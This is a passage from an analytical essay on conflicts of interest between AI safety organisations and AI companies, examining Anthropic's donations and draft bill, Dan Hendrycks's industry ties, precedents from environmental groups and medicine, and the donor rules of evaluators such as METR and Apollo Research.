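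The charge about racing is well supported. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and it is spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. The charge about safety pledges is also right in substance, though "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic published the revised RSP and its executives defended it in public. The words "amass power" are harder to assess because they suggest a motive. Anthropic's leaders may want to stay ahead because they enjoy power or because they don't trust anyone else with it.

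Nate Soares, who signed as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more careful version of the case the next day. In So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he doesn't know whether expecting to be safer than your competitors makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race. He thinks Dario Amodei falls short. Soares writes that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to what Coxon had said about Anthropic.

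In Nolan's article, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company by repeating its "race to the top" argument, without answering the individual charges. The signatories object to the company competing at all, so to them this defence is close to an admission.

People in AI safety can accept most of the factual charges and still object to the statement. It singles out one company for a race that several are running. Anthropic has made more demanding safety commitments than most of its rivals, and if the safety community attacks it hardest, other companies may conclude that they will be criticized less if they promise less. Mowshowitz thinks a person's verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard they expect it to be to make AI safe. If careful engineering is enough, the company looks quite good, but if the problem is much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

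Supporters of the statement can reply that no other company benefits as much from being known for safety. They can add that a careful company at the frontier may be more dangerous than a careless one behind it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

### The groups that did not sign

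The statement's website listed 92 signatories by name on the day it appeared. None of them gave an affiliation with METR, Redwood Research, 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving or Encode. Hendrycks has said that some groups agreed with the statement in private but did not sign because they feared for their relationships or their funding. He named none of them. (Hendrycks has ties to AI companies himself, which the next section examines.)

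As the organiser, Hendrycks was well placed to hear why people declined, and the earlier evidence on donations would lead us to expect fear of losing funding. But his account may overstate how many groups agreed with him, even if he accurately reported what they told him. A director who thinks the statement is unfair may find it easier to tell its author "I agree, but I can't sign" than to start an argument.

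Groups also had other possible reasons for not signing:

- An evaluator may avoid campaigns against any company whose models it has to assess. Readers might otherwise doubt its next report, whether that report was harsh or kind.
- A policy group may want Anthropic's support for a bill and judge that support more useful than its own signature.
- Some directors may agree that Anthropic is racing but reject the claim about its motives.
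- Others may not want to appear beside accelerationists who oppose nearly every law they support.
- Some may never have received an invitation, or may have had staff who disagreed.

The evaluator's and the policy group's reasons both result from ties to the company, but they don't amount to capture. A group can be right that it will do more good by staying on speaking terms with a company. The harm comes when outsiders take its silence as approval. The group could prevent much of this by publishing a general rule, such as never signing statements about individual companies, before anybody asks it to sign one.

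Researchers could test Hendrycks's claim by anonymously surveying safety groups' staff and comparing their views with their employers' public positions. They could also check whether the groups that declined signed the 2025 open letters criticising OpenAI's restructuring. The survey would be more informative, because a group that readily criticises OpenAI but never Anthropic might be protecting its relationship with Anthropic, or might just think that OpenAI behaves worse.

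### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Political campaigns bring safety groups and companies closer than most joint research does, because both want the same candidates or bills to win. Anthropic has twice given $20 million to Public First Action, a campaign group led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. The group supports candidates in both parties who favour safeguards on AI. It set out partly to counter Leading the Future, a political fund that had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. That fund's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

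The case for this alliance is that opponents of AI regulation had far more money than its supporters, and few donors outside the industry could have closed the gap quickly. Carson and Stewart also wanted stronger rules before Anthropic gave them anything, so its first gift can't explain their view.

Even so, Public First Action now has a lot to lose if Anthropic becomes unhappy with it. Early in 2026 the group hoped to raise between $50 million and $75 million, and two gifts of $20 million would make up more than half of even the higher figure. Spending restrictions can keep a donor's money out of particular races, but they do not remove this dependence, because the group's leaders may still hope for a third gift.

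The gifts may also change which kinds of regulation candidates consider. Anthropic supports disclosure rules, outside testing and limits on chip exports, but it has not given $40 million to a group that wants to halt frontier development. If candidates hear mostly from the groups it funds, they may come to think that disclosure and testing are the strongest measures anyone serious is proposing, even though everyone telling them so is sincere.

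### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026, reporters obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The episode showed how a company and its allies can agree that regulation is needed but disagree about nearly every important detail.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, publicly answered the critics. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his answer and criticizes much of it.

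| Issue | Anthropic's position | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only narrowly and in return for a strong national standard; states would keep rules on child protection, whistleblowers and liability | The draft's national standard was too weak to justify the state powers it removed |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Department would ask a federal court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment | Officials might have to meet a high burden of proof before they could stop a danger that nobody could later undo |
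| Level of risk covered | The draft took its threshold from Californian law | Recent accidents have made a lower threshold politically possible |

The dispute over the government's power to block models matters most for safety groups. Cimino compared this power with emergency orders on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals, and said courts should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz replied that even workplace law lets the labour secretary obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it afterwards. He also expects that the government would depend on the evaluator, probably chosen by the company, for all its inside information. A lenient evaluator could therefore leave officials with too little evidence to go to court.

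Anthropic's draft uses the threshold from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Safety groups had accepted that threshold as a compromise when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz argues that they no longer needed to after the attack on Hugging Face, and that by putting it in the draft, Anthropic had signalled that it would accept even less after bargaining. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

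Nathan Calvin's criticism was more striking because he was not an opponent of Anthropic. His group, Encode, had co-sponsored SB 53, which the company endorsed. Calvin objected that the draft seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments, while setting an enormously high bar for the federal government to block them. This was part of the longer list of complaints that Dario Amodei answered in October.

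Amodei praised Calvin's investigative work and said something would be wrong if a company Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day. But he rejected Calvin's overall argument, saying that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the "race to the top" strategy. He also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

A courteous reply is easy for a company to give, so the exchange is weak evidence that critics have nothing to fear. Cimino's answer is more useful evidence, because within days of the leak he promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had published another essay with five things that AI legislation should include. If Encode and others had kept quiet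 out of loyalty to an ally, Anthropic would have had less reason to make any of these changes.

Encode's conduct also helps distinguish an alliance from capture. It worked alongside Anthropic on one law, then opposed the company on another when their aims diverged. A captured group would have found reasons to like the new draft or said nothing. Agreement alone is weak evidence of capture, since a group and a company can reach the same view independently. We learn more by seeing whether the group follows when the company changes its position. The same test could apply to Public First Action if its largest donor ever backs a bill that the group would oppose if anyone else backed it.

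### Three strategies

Safety groups that want to influence AI companies have broadly three options.

| Strategy | What it involves | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | A group avoids partnerships and campaigns against the companies, as PauseAI does | It can criticise freely | It may know little about what happens inside them |
| Limited cooperation | A group works with a company on a defined problem, under written terms | It can obtain practical changes | The company may get credit for more than it changed |
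| Division of labour | Some groups work with companies while others put pressure on them from outside | Companies face both expertise and pressure | The insiders may grow much richer than the outsiders |

Environmental groups have tried all three approaches with companies whose products they considered harmful. Their experience shows what made some partnerships work better than others, although it is not a controlled test and a hamburger box is much easier to understand than an AI model.

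### The Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's

In August 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American charity, agreed to study McDonald's waste with the company. Many environmentalists saw the chain as a symbol of throwaway packaging. EDF took no money from McDonald's and paid its own costs. Either side could leave, and if they disagreed about the findings, each could publish its own conclusions. McDonald's could not use EDF's name in its marketing without permission.

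That November, McDonald's announced that it would replace its polystyrene burger boxes with paper wraps, which took up 70% to 90% less space. The final report in 1991 listed 42 measures to reduce waste. EDF later calculated that over ten years the company had avoided using 300 million pounds of packaging and cut waste in its restaurants by 30%. Those figures are EDF's assessment of its own project, but any customer could see that the boxes were gone.

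Protests also contributed to this result. The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, a grassroots group, had run a "McToxics" campaign against the boxes since 1987, and customers had posted boxes back to the company. Some campaigners resented EDF and McDonald's sharing the credit. We can't tell how much McDonald's would have changed without the protests, or how well it would have made the changes without EDF's engineers.

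The partnership also asked for changes that McDonald's could easily afford. Less packaging often meant lower costs, and EDF did not ask the company to sell fewer hamburgers. An AI safety group might have similar success in helping Anthropic block attempts to make biological weapons, a goal the company shares. The McDonald's case gives much less reason to think that a friendly partnership would persuade a company to slow its main business.

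### The Sierra Club and the gas industry

The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups in the United States, chose a closer alliance with the natural gas industry. Between 2007 and 2010 it accepted more than $25 million from the industry, mostly from people connected with Chesapeake Energy, for its campaign to close coal-fired power stations. Burning gas produces less carbon dioxide than burning coal, so the club had an environmental reason to prefer it. Chesapeake stood to sell more gas wherever a coal plant closed.

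The alliance worked while the two sides had a common rival, but it became a problem as gas drilling spread and some of the club's members began to fight wells near their homes. The public and most members did not know about the donations. Michael Brune, who became the club's executive director in 2010, ended the donations that year and turned down roughly $30 million more that the club had expected. *Time* magazine revealed the donations in February 2012, and the club launched a campaign against natural gas later that year.

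The money may not have changed the leaders' opinion of gas, since many environmentalists then saw it as a useful bridge to cleaner energy. But the club could no longer show that its position was independent, and its secrecy made even honest judgements look paid for. The club also found that an ally against one harmful industry can become the next problem. A safety group that helps Anthropic defeat less cautious rivals could face the same problem, because Anthropic might then lead the race that the group wants to slow.

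Brune's decision also shows that a group can recover its independence. The club gave up a large sum and went on to campaign against its former donor's product. Giving up the money was easier for the Sierra Club than it would be for many safety groups, because the club had hundreds of thousands of members and could attract other large donors. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg's foundation gave the club's coal campaign $50 million.

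### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

The argument for a division of labour depends partly on what sociologists call a radical flank effect, in which a radical group changes how people respond to a moderate one in the same movement. People may find the moderates more reasonable by comparison, or they may come to dislike the whole movement.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a more radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, published in 2022, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. In each experiment, they varied the description of the radical group and kept the description of the moderate group the same. People supported the moderate group more when the radical group used tactics such as property destruction, apparently because the moderates then seemed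 less extreme. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

A study of real protests found a smaller change in the same direction. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate conference took place in the same month, so the protests may not explain the whole rise.

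Radical tactics can still harm the groups that use them. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. This is consistent with the radical flank effect, since the same protest could make its organisers unpopular while helping a moderate group.

These results support a division of labour in AI less than they may seem to. PauseAI has a radical aim, but its protests are lawful and peaceful, and Simpson and colleagues found no benefit from a radical aim alone. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman's study of the American climate debate offers stronger support. They analysed about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015, when the activist Bill McKibben and his group 350.org urged universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The demand won limited acceptance, but milder ideas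 such as a carbon tax gained attention and legitimacy. Other events could have contributed, and the researchers could not observe what would have happened without McKibben. He has since signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

None of these studies measured whether a company changed its behaviour, which is what AI safety groups most want to know. Public support can help pass a law, but a company might respond to it by dealing only with the friendliest insider group. Insiders also have a reason to disown outsiders, especially if the company asks them to, even though pressure from outsiders is what makes insiders useful.

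Funding could make this worse. If donors from the AI companies fund the insiders and nobody funds the outsiders, there will be no real division of labour. An insider group that justifies its restraint by pointing to louder critics should therefore check that those critics can still afford to operate.

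## How to judge whether a tie is an unacceptable conflict of interest

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best have worked for a company that builds it, taken funding from one, or made close friends at one. A safety group that refused every such tie would have trouble hiring experts, but it would lose its credibility if it accepted them all, so it needs a way to tell which ones are acceptable.

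Medicine has had the same difficulty for decades, because the doctors who know most about a new drug have often worked with its maker. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the standard account in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A US Institute of Medicine committee developed his account further in a 2009 National Academies report, whose second chapter is *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*.

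### The standard test

On this account, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances, not an act. Someone who skews a finding for money has committed misconduct, which calls for an investigation rather than a conflict policy. The committee objects to a secondary interest only when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision.

The committee also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two duties conflict and neither clearly comes first. The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had a conflict of obligation, since a candid report and future invitations to investigate would both help to reduce AI risk. But they also had a conflict of interest, because their organisations benefit from being invited back.

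The committee judges a conflict's severity by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. It asks three questions about each factor.

| Part of the test | Question | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of undue influence | How valuable is the secondary interest? | A $50,000 gift is a quarter of a $200,000 budget but a tiny part of a $20 million one |
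| | How long and close is the relationship? | A board seat creates a closer relationship than a fee for one talk |
| | How much freedom of judgement does the person have? | A lead researcher decides which results to report, while an assistant runs the tests |
| Seriousness of possible harm | What is at stake? | An error about whether a model can escape control matters more than one about its spelling |
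| | How many people could a biased decision affect? | Advice on a national law affects more people than advice to one job applicant |
| | How far can others check the decision? | Outsiders can repeat a published test, but not one that used confidential data |

The answers to these questions don't add up to a score, and people can reasonably disagree about them. Money also isn't the only measure of an interest's value, because small gifts can sustain a relationship that matters far more than the gifts. According to the National Academies chapter, a payment that raises one person's income is more worrying than the same sum paid to an institution that supervises how its staff spend it. Review by colleagues lowers the risk only if the reviewers are independent themselves.

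Even a fairly severe conflict can be tolerable if the relationship does enough good. In the committee's example, a medical centre might let a scientist help design an early trial of a promising discovery, even though she holds the patent, because nobody else knows how to make and use the product safely. On this approach, a tie is unacceptable when the risk that remains after any safeguards is greater than what the tie contributes to the group's purpose.

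This makes access easier to justify than money. Only Anthropic can provide access to its unreleased models, but a group that needs $1 million can look for it elsewhere.

### Why good character does not settle the matter

Other people can't reliably tell whether a conflict of interest has affected someone's work. People with a conflict often say they would never let it do so, and they may be right, but a research project involves hundreds of small decisions, and investigating the motives behind each one would be slow, intrusive and probably inconclusive. They may not know themselves, as the auditing experiments suggested. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* page on conflicts of interest warns that, for this reason, unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct.

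A better reply is "Judge my work, not my finances." This works when readers can check the work before anyone relies on it. But a legislator cannot rerun an evaluator's tests, and people may discover a mistake about a dangerous model only after the model has done harm. For many of the decisions, a capable person could also give good reasons either way. In such cases, people have to decide partly by whether they trust the author.

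According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, conflicts of interest can undermine trust in research even when there is no evidence that its quality has suffered. If an evaluator has taken money from a company's competitor, a government may therefore not believe its warning that the company's model is dangerous, even if the evaluator is honest.

A company's good character affects only part of the test. If Anthropic usually behaves well, a lenient evaluator has fewer failures to miss, so the expected harm is smaller. But the evaluator is no less likely to be lenient, and may be more likely to be if its staff like and admire the company. The committee does allow people to consider past behaviour in similar situations. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR criticised it, which is a better reason to worry somewhat less about METR's next report than the sincerity of Anthropic's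 founders.

### Objections to conflict rules

Many researchers find rules that cover only money naive, because everybody has interests and such rules seem to ignore most of what sways people. An academic who takes no company money still wants promotion, and a campaigner wants her campaign to succeed.

The committee agrees that ambition, recognition and friendship are secondary interests. It thinks rules should concentrate on money because people can measure it and give it up, not because it always corrupts more. An evaluator can sell her shares, for example, but can't stop wanting a successful career. Even if everyone has some interests, it doesn't follow that everyone's are equally strong, or that adding a large financial stake makes no difference.

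The committee also warns against rules that go too far. Some institutions tell their staff to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, which lets anyone with a suspicion accuse a staff member. The committee would allow such accusations only in circumstances that a written policy names and that experience has shown to be risky. Attending the same conference as an Anthropic employee would not be grounds for an accusation.

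#### Beliefs

A harder objection is that beliefs can bias people as much as money does. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), goes further and treats belief as a danger in itself. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns about utilitarians at AI companies, who want as much wellbeing as possible, whoever or whatever experiences it. He argues that they might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

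If someone really held that view, conflict rules would be the wrong remedy. Such a person would have a different primary interest from the group's, rather than neglecting the group's primary interest for the sake of a secondary one. Selling shares or stepping aside from one decision would not help, and their colleagues would need to know about the different interest and argue with it.

Belief in a safety group's own cause should not count as a conflict either. If a group disqualified everyone who feared AI, it would have to hire people who saw no point in its work. Belief can still make people careless with evidence that suits them, but open methods and critical reviewers address this better than recusal, because people can't separate themselves from their opinions.

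Anything a person would lose by changing their mind should count as a conflict of interest. Suppose two researchers both think that Anthropic makes the world safer. One could announce tomorrow that she had been wrong and suffer only some embarrassment. The other has persuaded 30 friends to work there, lives with three of them and runs a programme that depends on the company's reputation. Only the second has a serious conflict of interest. This test also applies to critics, since a campaigner who has built a career on attacking Anthropic would lose a lot by concluding that the company was right.

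#### Expertise

Strict rules can also exclude the people who know most. The Independent's *Subtle hand of interest* describes how the *New England Journal of Medicine* refused to publish articles by authors with a financial conflict of interest. The journal then found it almost impossible to publish editorials on some subjects, such as dermatology, because every possible author had ties to a drug company. In 2002 it relaxed its rule so that only significant financial interests disqualified an author.

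AI has a similar shortage, and a rule against using former company employees would exclude some of the best evaluators. But a group can use someone's knowledge without letting them decide. A former Anthropic engineer can explain how the company monitors its agents, and a colleague without ties can judge whether the monitoring is good enough. If a field has no qualified person without ties, that is a strong reason to train and pay some, and groups should still ask about ties.

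#### Accusations in place of arguments

People can accuse critics of a conflict of interest to avoid answering their arguments. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for billionaires behind the scenes. OpenAI had also sent subpoenas to nonprofits that criticised it. The groups told Zeff they saw this as intimidation. Even if one of them had taken a rival's money, its criticism of OpenAI could still have been correct.

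A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, not evidence that the claim is false. It matters more when readers can't check the claim themselves. If a critic with a conflict quotes a company's published policy, readers can look up the policy, but if the same critic says that the company's secret tests were sloppy, readers have to rely mostly on the critic's word.

People who face such an accusation can often answer with evidence from someone else. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers to counter talk of a corporate plot. The survey also found that 72% of them wanted safety research to get more priority. Readers can accept that figure without trusting an AI company or Alexander.

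### Four cases

The table applies the test to four ties. The second and third are invented, with numbers that make the conflict fairly severe.

| Tie | Likelihood of undue influence | Seriousness of possible harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator uses free model credits from companies it assesses | Low if it could easily pay for them | High, because outsiders can check little of its work | Acceptable if it discloses the credits and could manage without them |
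| An advocacy group gets 40% of its budget from a company founder | High, because it hopes for further gifts and decides freely what to campaign for | High, because its silence could affect national law and nobody would notice | Unacceptable if it works on laws that affect the company |
| A grantmaker's spouse is a company executive with shares | High, because the household's wealth depends on the company | High, because rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason | Unacceptable for grants related to AI, acceptable for unrelated ones |
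| A critic of one company has links to its competitor or to a firm that could profit from the criticism | High with a large shareholding, lower for a nearly unpaid advisory role | Moderate, because readers can check most public arguments | Shares are unacceptable, and the role is acceptable if the critic discloses it |

METR is an example of the first case. It uses the credits for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they subsidise the whole organisation. But its income comes from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and a British government institute, and it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies, so no company can threaten its budget by cutting off the credits. A new evaluator with $1 million a year that used $400,000 of free credits would be in a much weaker position.

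METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not remove. Pooled funds are a possible weakness, because their donors may include company employees who had no say in the grant to METR.

For the second case, suppose an advocacy group spends $15 million a year, $6 million of it from a founder of Anthropic. The founder sincerely wants regulation and never mentions the group's work. When Anthropic proposes a weak bill, the group's director must choose between opposing it loudly, opposing it quietly and working on something else. She can defend any of these choices as strategy, and she knows the wrong one might cost the group 40% of its budget. No outsider could tell whether the gift had affected her decision.

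A single gift of $150,000, or 1% of the budget, would be a much smaller problem. The problem would also be much smaller if the founder paid a large gift in full at the start and could not take it back, although the director might still feel grateful or hope for another. The $6 million could help to pass a good law, which is the usual defence of it. But this benefit is largest for laws that the founder's company supports, and the founder's money is least needed for those because the company can lobby for them itself.

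The third case involves more money than it may appear to. If a grantmaker earns $200,000 a year and her husband holds $30 million of shares in his employer, a 2% fall in the share price costs the couple $600,000, or three years of her salary. She also cares about his career and hears his side of every dispute. She can't reasonably be expected to end her marriage, so her job has to change. She could fund malaria research without difficulty. In AI safety, stepping aside only from grants to her husband's company would not be enough, because she could still turn down its critics or fund studies of its rivals. When Holden Karnofsky moved to Carnegie in 2024, he was concerned about his role in funding decisions partly because of this kind of conflict.

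### Dan Hendrycks, xAI and Gray Swan

The fourth case is real and involves Hendrycks, one of Anthropic's most prominent critics. Besides running CAIS, he has had links to at least three AI firms. In 2023 he became a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. TIME reports that he took $1 a year and no shares, to avoid conflicts of interest. He expected xAI to become a leading developer and wanted to help make its systems safe. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in November 2024 he took a similar role, for $12 a year, at Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers. He had also co-founded and partly owned the third firm, Gray Swan, which makes AI security tools.

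Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan became controversial during the debate on SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks testified for it on 2 July. Gray Swan did not launch publicly until two weeks later, so legislators were unlikely to know about his stake unless he had told them. Soon after the launch, Brandon Gorrell of the online publication Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market for AI safety checks that he was helping the state to create.

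Hendrycks had answered similar suggestions by saying that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits the bill required. He said these would resemble an accounting firm's check that a company had done what it promised. Gorrell objected that companies would still need tools like Gray Swan's to produce the evidence for auditors. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. It also said its business did not depend on the bill and that it would never be a compliance auditor.

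Gray Swan would probably have gained from the bill, because a law that made developers take safety more seriously would have increased demand for safety tools. Any gain would have been indirect, since Hendrycks had a good case that the company would not sell the audits, and the bill covered only the most expensive models. It was still enough to create a conflict of interest, which was severe given the size of his stake and his influence over the bill. He did not need the shares to give legislators useful advice on AI risk, so keeping them while he campaigned would have been unacceptable. He was right to give them up, but he should have done so before he testified.

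The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives the bill's supporters' side, values the shares at about $20 million. It says Hendrycks has a reputation for being incorruptible and calls his accusers "trolls" who tried to turn the shares into a conflict of interest. Giving up that much money is strong evidence of sincerity, but the shares were a conflict whatever his motives or his accusers' were. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In November, Hendrycks said that he held no equity in any of the companies he advised, which suggests that he had completed the sale or gift by then.

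Some of the bill's opponents had financial interests too. The same post quotes a complaint that *Fortune* published an attack on the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, without mentioning her AI start-up. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill, was one of the start-up's backers. Anyone who thought Hendrycks's shares were worth reporting should have thought the same of her stake in the start-up.

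Hendrycks's role as an adviser to xAI mattered less in the debate over SB 1047. Musk and xAI supported the bill, but it would also have regulated xAI, so loyalty to the company gave him no obvious reason to favour it. The role matters more when he compares xAI with its competitors. In July 2025 a researcher at Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without documenting any safety tests. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that Hendrycks called it "false" that xAI had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He was well placed to know, but readers without the test results had to rely on the word of an xAI adviser.

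Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised xAI over the same model. In the post, quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*, he said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. This disclosure required little of him, and readers could take his interest into account as they read his criticism.

The same question arises over the MisAnthropic Statement, which CAIS led in November 2026. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile for an AI conference in Singapore, listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025, and he still had the role when he defended Grok 4 that July. Neither source shows whether he kept it until the statement, 16 months later. CAIS has since gained another link to xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced in June that Kim, an early xAI employee, would lead CAIS's research and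 strategy. Early employees of start-ups usually receive shares, and the announcement does not mention whether Kim kept any. If he did, they could be a much larger interest than Hendrycks's dollar a year.

These links do not refute the statement. Its claims about Anthropic's safety pledges and its race to build self-improving AI rest mostly on public documents, which readers can check. The choice to single out Anthropic is harder to check, and people with ties to a rival have a reason to make it. But CAIS has also had indirect ties to Anthropic. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that CAIS received more than 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. If CAIS simply served its backers, it would have been unlikely to organise that statement. It is reasonable for Hendrycks to criticise Anthropic as much as he likes, provided that he states any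 current link to xAI each time, but he should not evaluate Anthropic's models.

### How the verdict depends on what a group does

The committee thinks rules can fairly differ by role, since a dean can do more damage than a laboratory technician. The same applies to safety groups. For example, a woman married to an engineer at Anthropic might work for each of four kinds of group in turn.

She works at a research institute, where she studies how language models represent facts. She publishes her methods, and other researchers can repeat her experiments on models that anyone can download, so her marriage hardly matters and disclosing it is enough. It would matter more if she decided which questions the institute studied, because repeating its experiments would not show whether her marriage had influenced her decision not to start a project.

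If she worked at an evaluator, she could do a great deal of harm by being slightly too generous, because the public often sees only her conclusions. She should not assess Anthropic or write comparisons between Anthropic and its rivals. An evaluator has to accept some dependence on companies to get access, so it has more reason to be strict about money and family ties, which it can avoid.

At an advocacy group, people expect her to take a side, and they can judge her public arguments themselves. She could campaign for better protection against biological weapons with little difficulty. But she should not help decide whether the group supports a bill Anthropic drafted, because that decision may depend on private strategy that outsiders will never see. Advocacy groups also need less from companies than evaluators do, so they have a weaker excuse for any close ties.

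The marriage causes the most trouble if she works at a funder. She can turn down an application for many legitimate reasons, and few people will know which one was decisive. Her choices also affect which other groups survive, including those meant to spot conflicts of interest. She would have to step aside from any grant that could help or hurt Anthropic or its rivals, which might leave her with almost nothing to do at a funder that specialises in AI safety.

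A group with several functions has to judge a tie separately for each one. An industry tie that causes no problem for CAIS's technical papers might be serious when CAIS decides which company to attack. Because a group's director is usually involved in all of its activities, a tie held by the director should meet the standard for the most sensitive activity, even if most of the staff do work that anybody can check.

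## Rules that safety and advocacy groups can adopt

A director who has just been offered a lot of money is in a poor position to judge whether it would create a severe conflict of interest. Written rules help because a group can agree on them before it knows who will offer what. No single rule covers every tie to an AI company, and each rule has loopholes and requires the group to give something up.

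### Limits on who can give, and how much

The most direct rule is a ban on certain donors, which removes the financial tie. METR has tightened its ban in stages. It said in an early fundraising post that it had taken no payment from AI companies for evaluations but was open to gifts from their employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts stayed below half of its funding. By March 2026 it was refusing money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it was generally much stricter in practice and had turned down gifts to protect its impartiality. METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept any gift that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. It also publishes a full conflict of interest policy and separate principles for its work with companies.

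A ban is expensive for a group that competes with AI companies for staff. METR wrote in the early post that it needs researchers who might otherwise work at those companies, and that rising pay there made its hiring depend on fundraising. METR can afford a complete ban now because it has many other donors, but a new group might not survive one.

Donors can avoid a ban that depends on who employs them. METR's rule, as worded, does not cover investors, or people who recently left a company and still own its shares. METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first investment round. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a similar gap in AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. AEF-1 allows an evaluator's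 donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Some evaluators don't think company money is the problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks evaluators should charge the companies a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the results, and any other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. A fee for defined work probably creates less gratitude than a gift. But an evaluator that charges a market price may still want the client to hire it again, as financial auditors do.

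| Group | Published rule on money from AI companies and their staff | As of |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses both, but uses free model access | Late 2026 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses both, though it describes the ban on employees' gifts as current practice | March 2026 |
| Transluce | May accept both, and publishes the share of its revenue from each | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Accepts company money for specific projects, and asks whether it will keep editorial control | Late 2026 |
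| Apollo Research | Accepts market-rate fees from companies it evaluates, but no other grants | November 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published conflict of interest policy on gifts from AI company staff | March 2026 |

The last row comes from a survey by Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes. A missing policy is not evidence of capture. The Center for AI Safety and others signed the MisAnthropic Statement eight months after the survey. But without a published policy, outsiders cannot tell whether a group would turn down a large gift from a company's staff.

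A cap on the share of funding from any one donor lets a group keep that donor but limits how much it would lose if the donor left. The international ethics code for accountants has a similar rule. If one listed client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, another accountant has to review the audit, and after five such years the firm normally has to resign.

Few safety groups could meet a limit that strict. Epoch AI has disclosed amounts for about $50 million in donations since 2022, and roughly 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A 15% cap would have left Epoch a small fraction of its present size. Donors can also evade a cap by splitting a gift among relatives or sending it through several funds. To prevent similar splitting, US tax law counts a donor and close relatives as one person when testing whether a charity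 has broad public support.

### Pooled funds, blind funds and endowments

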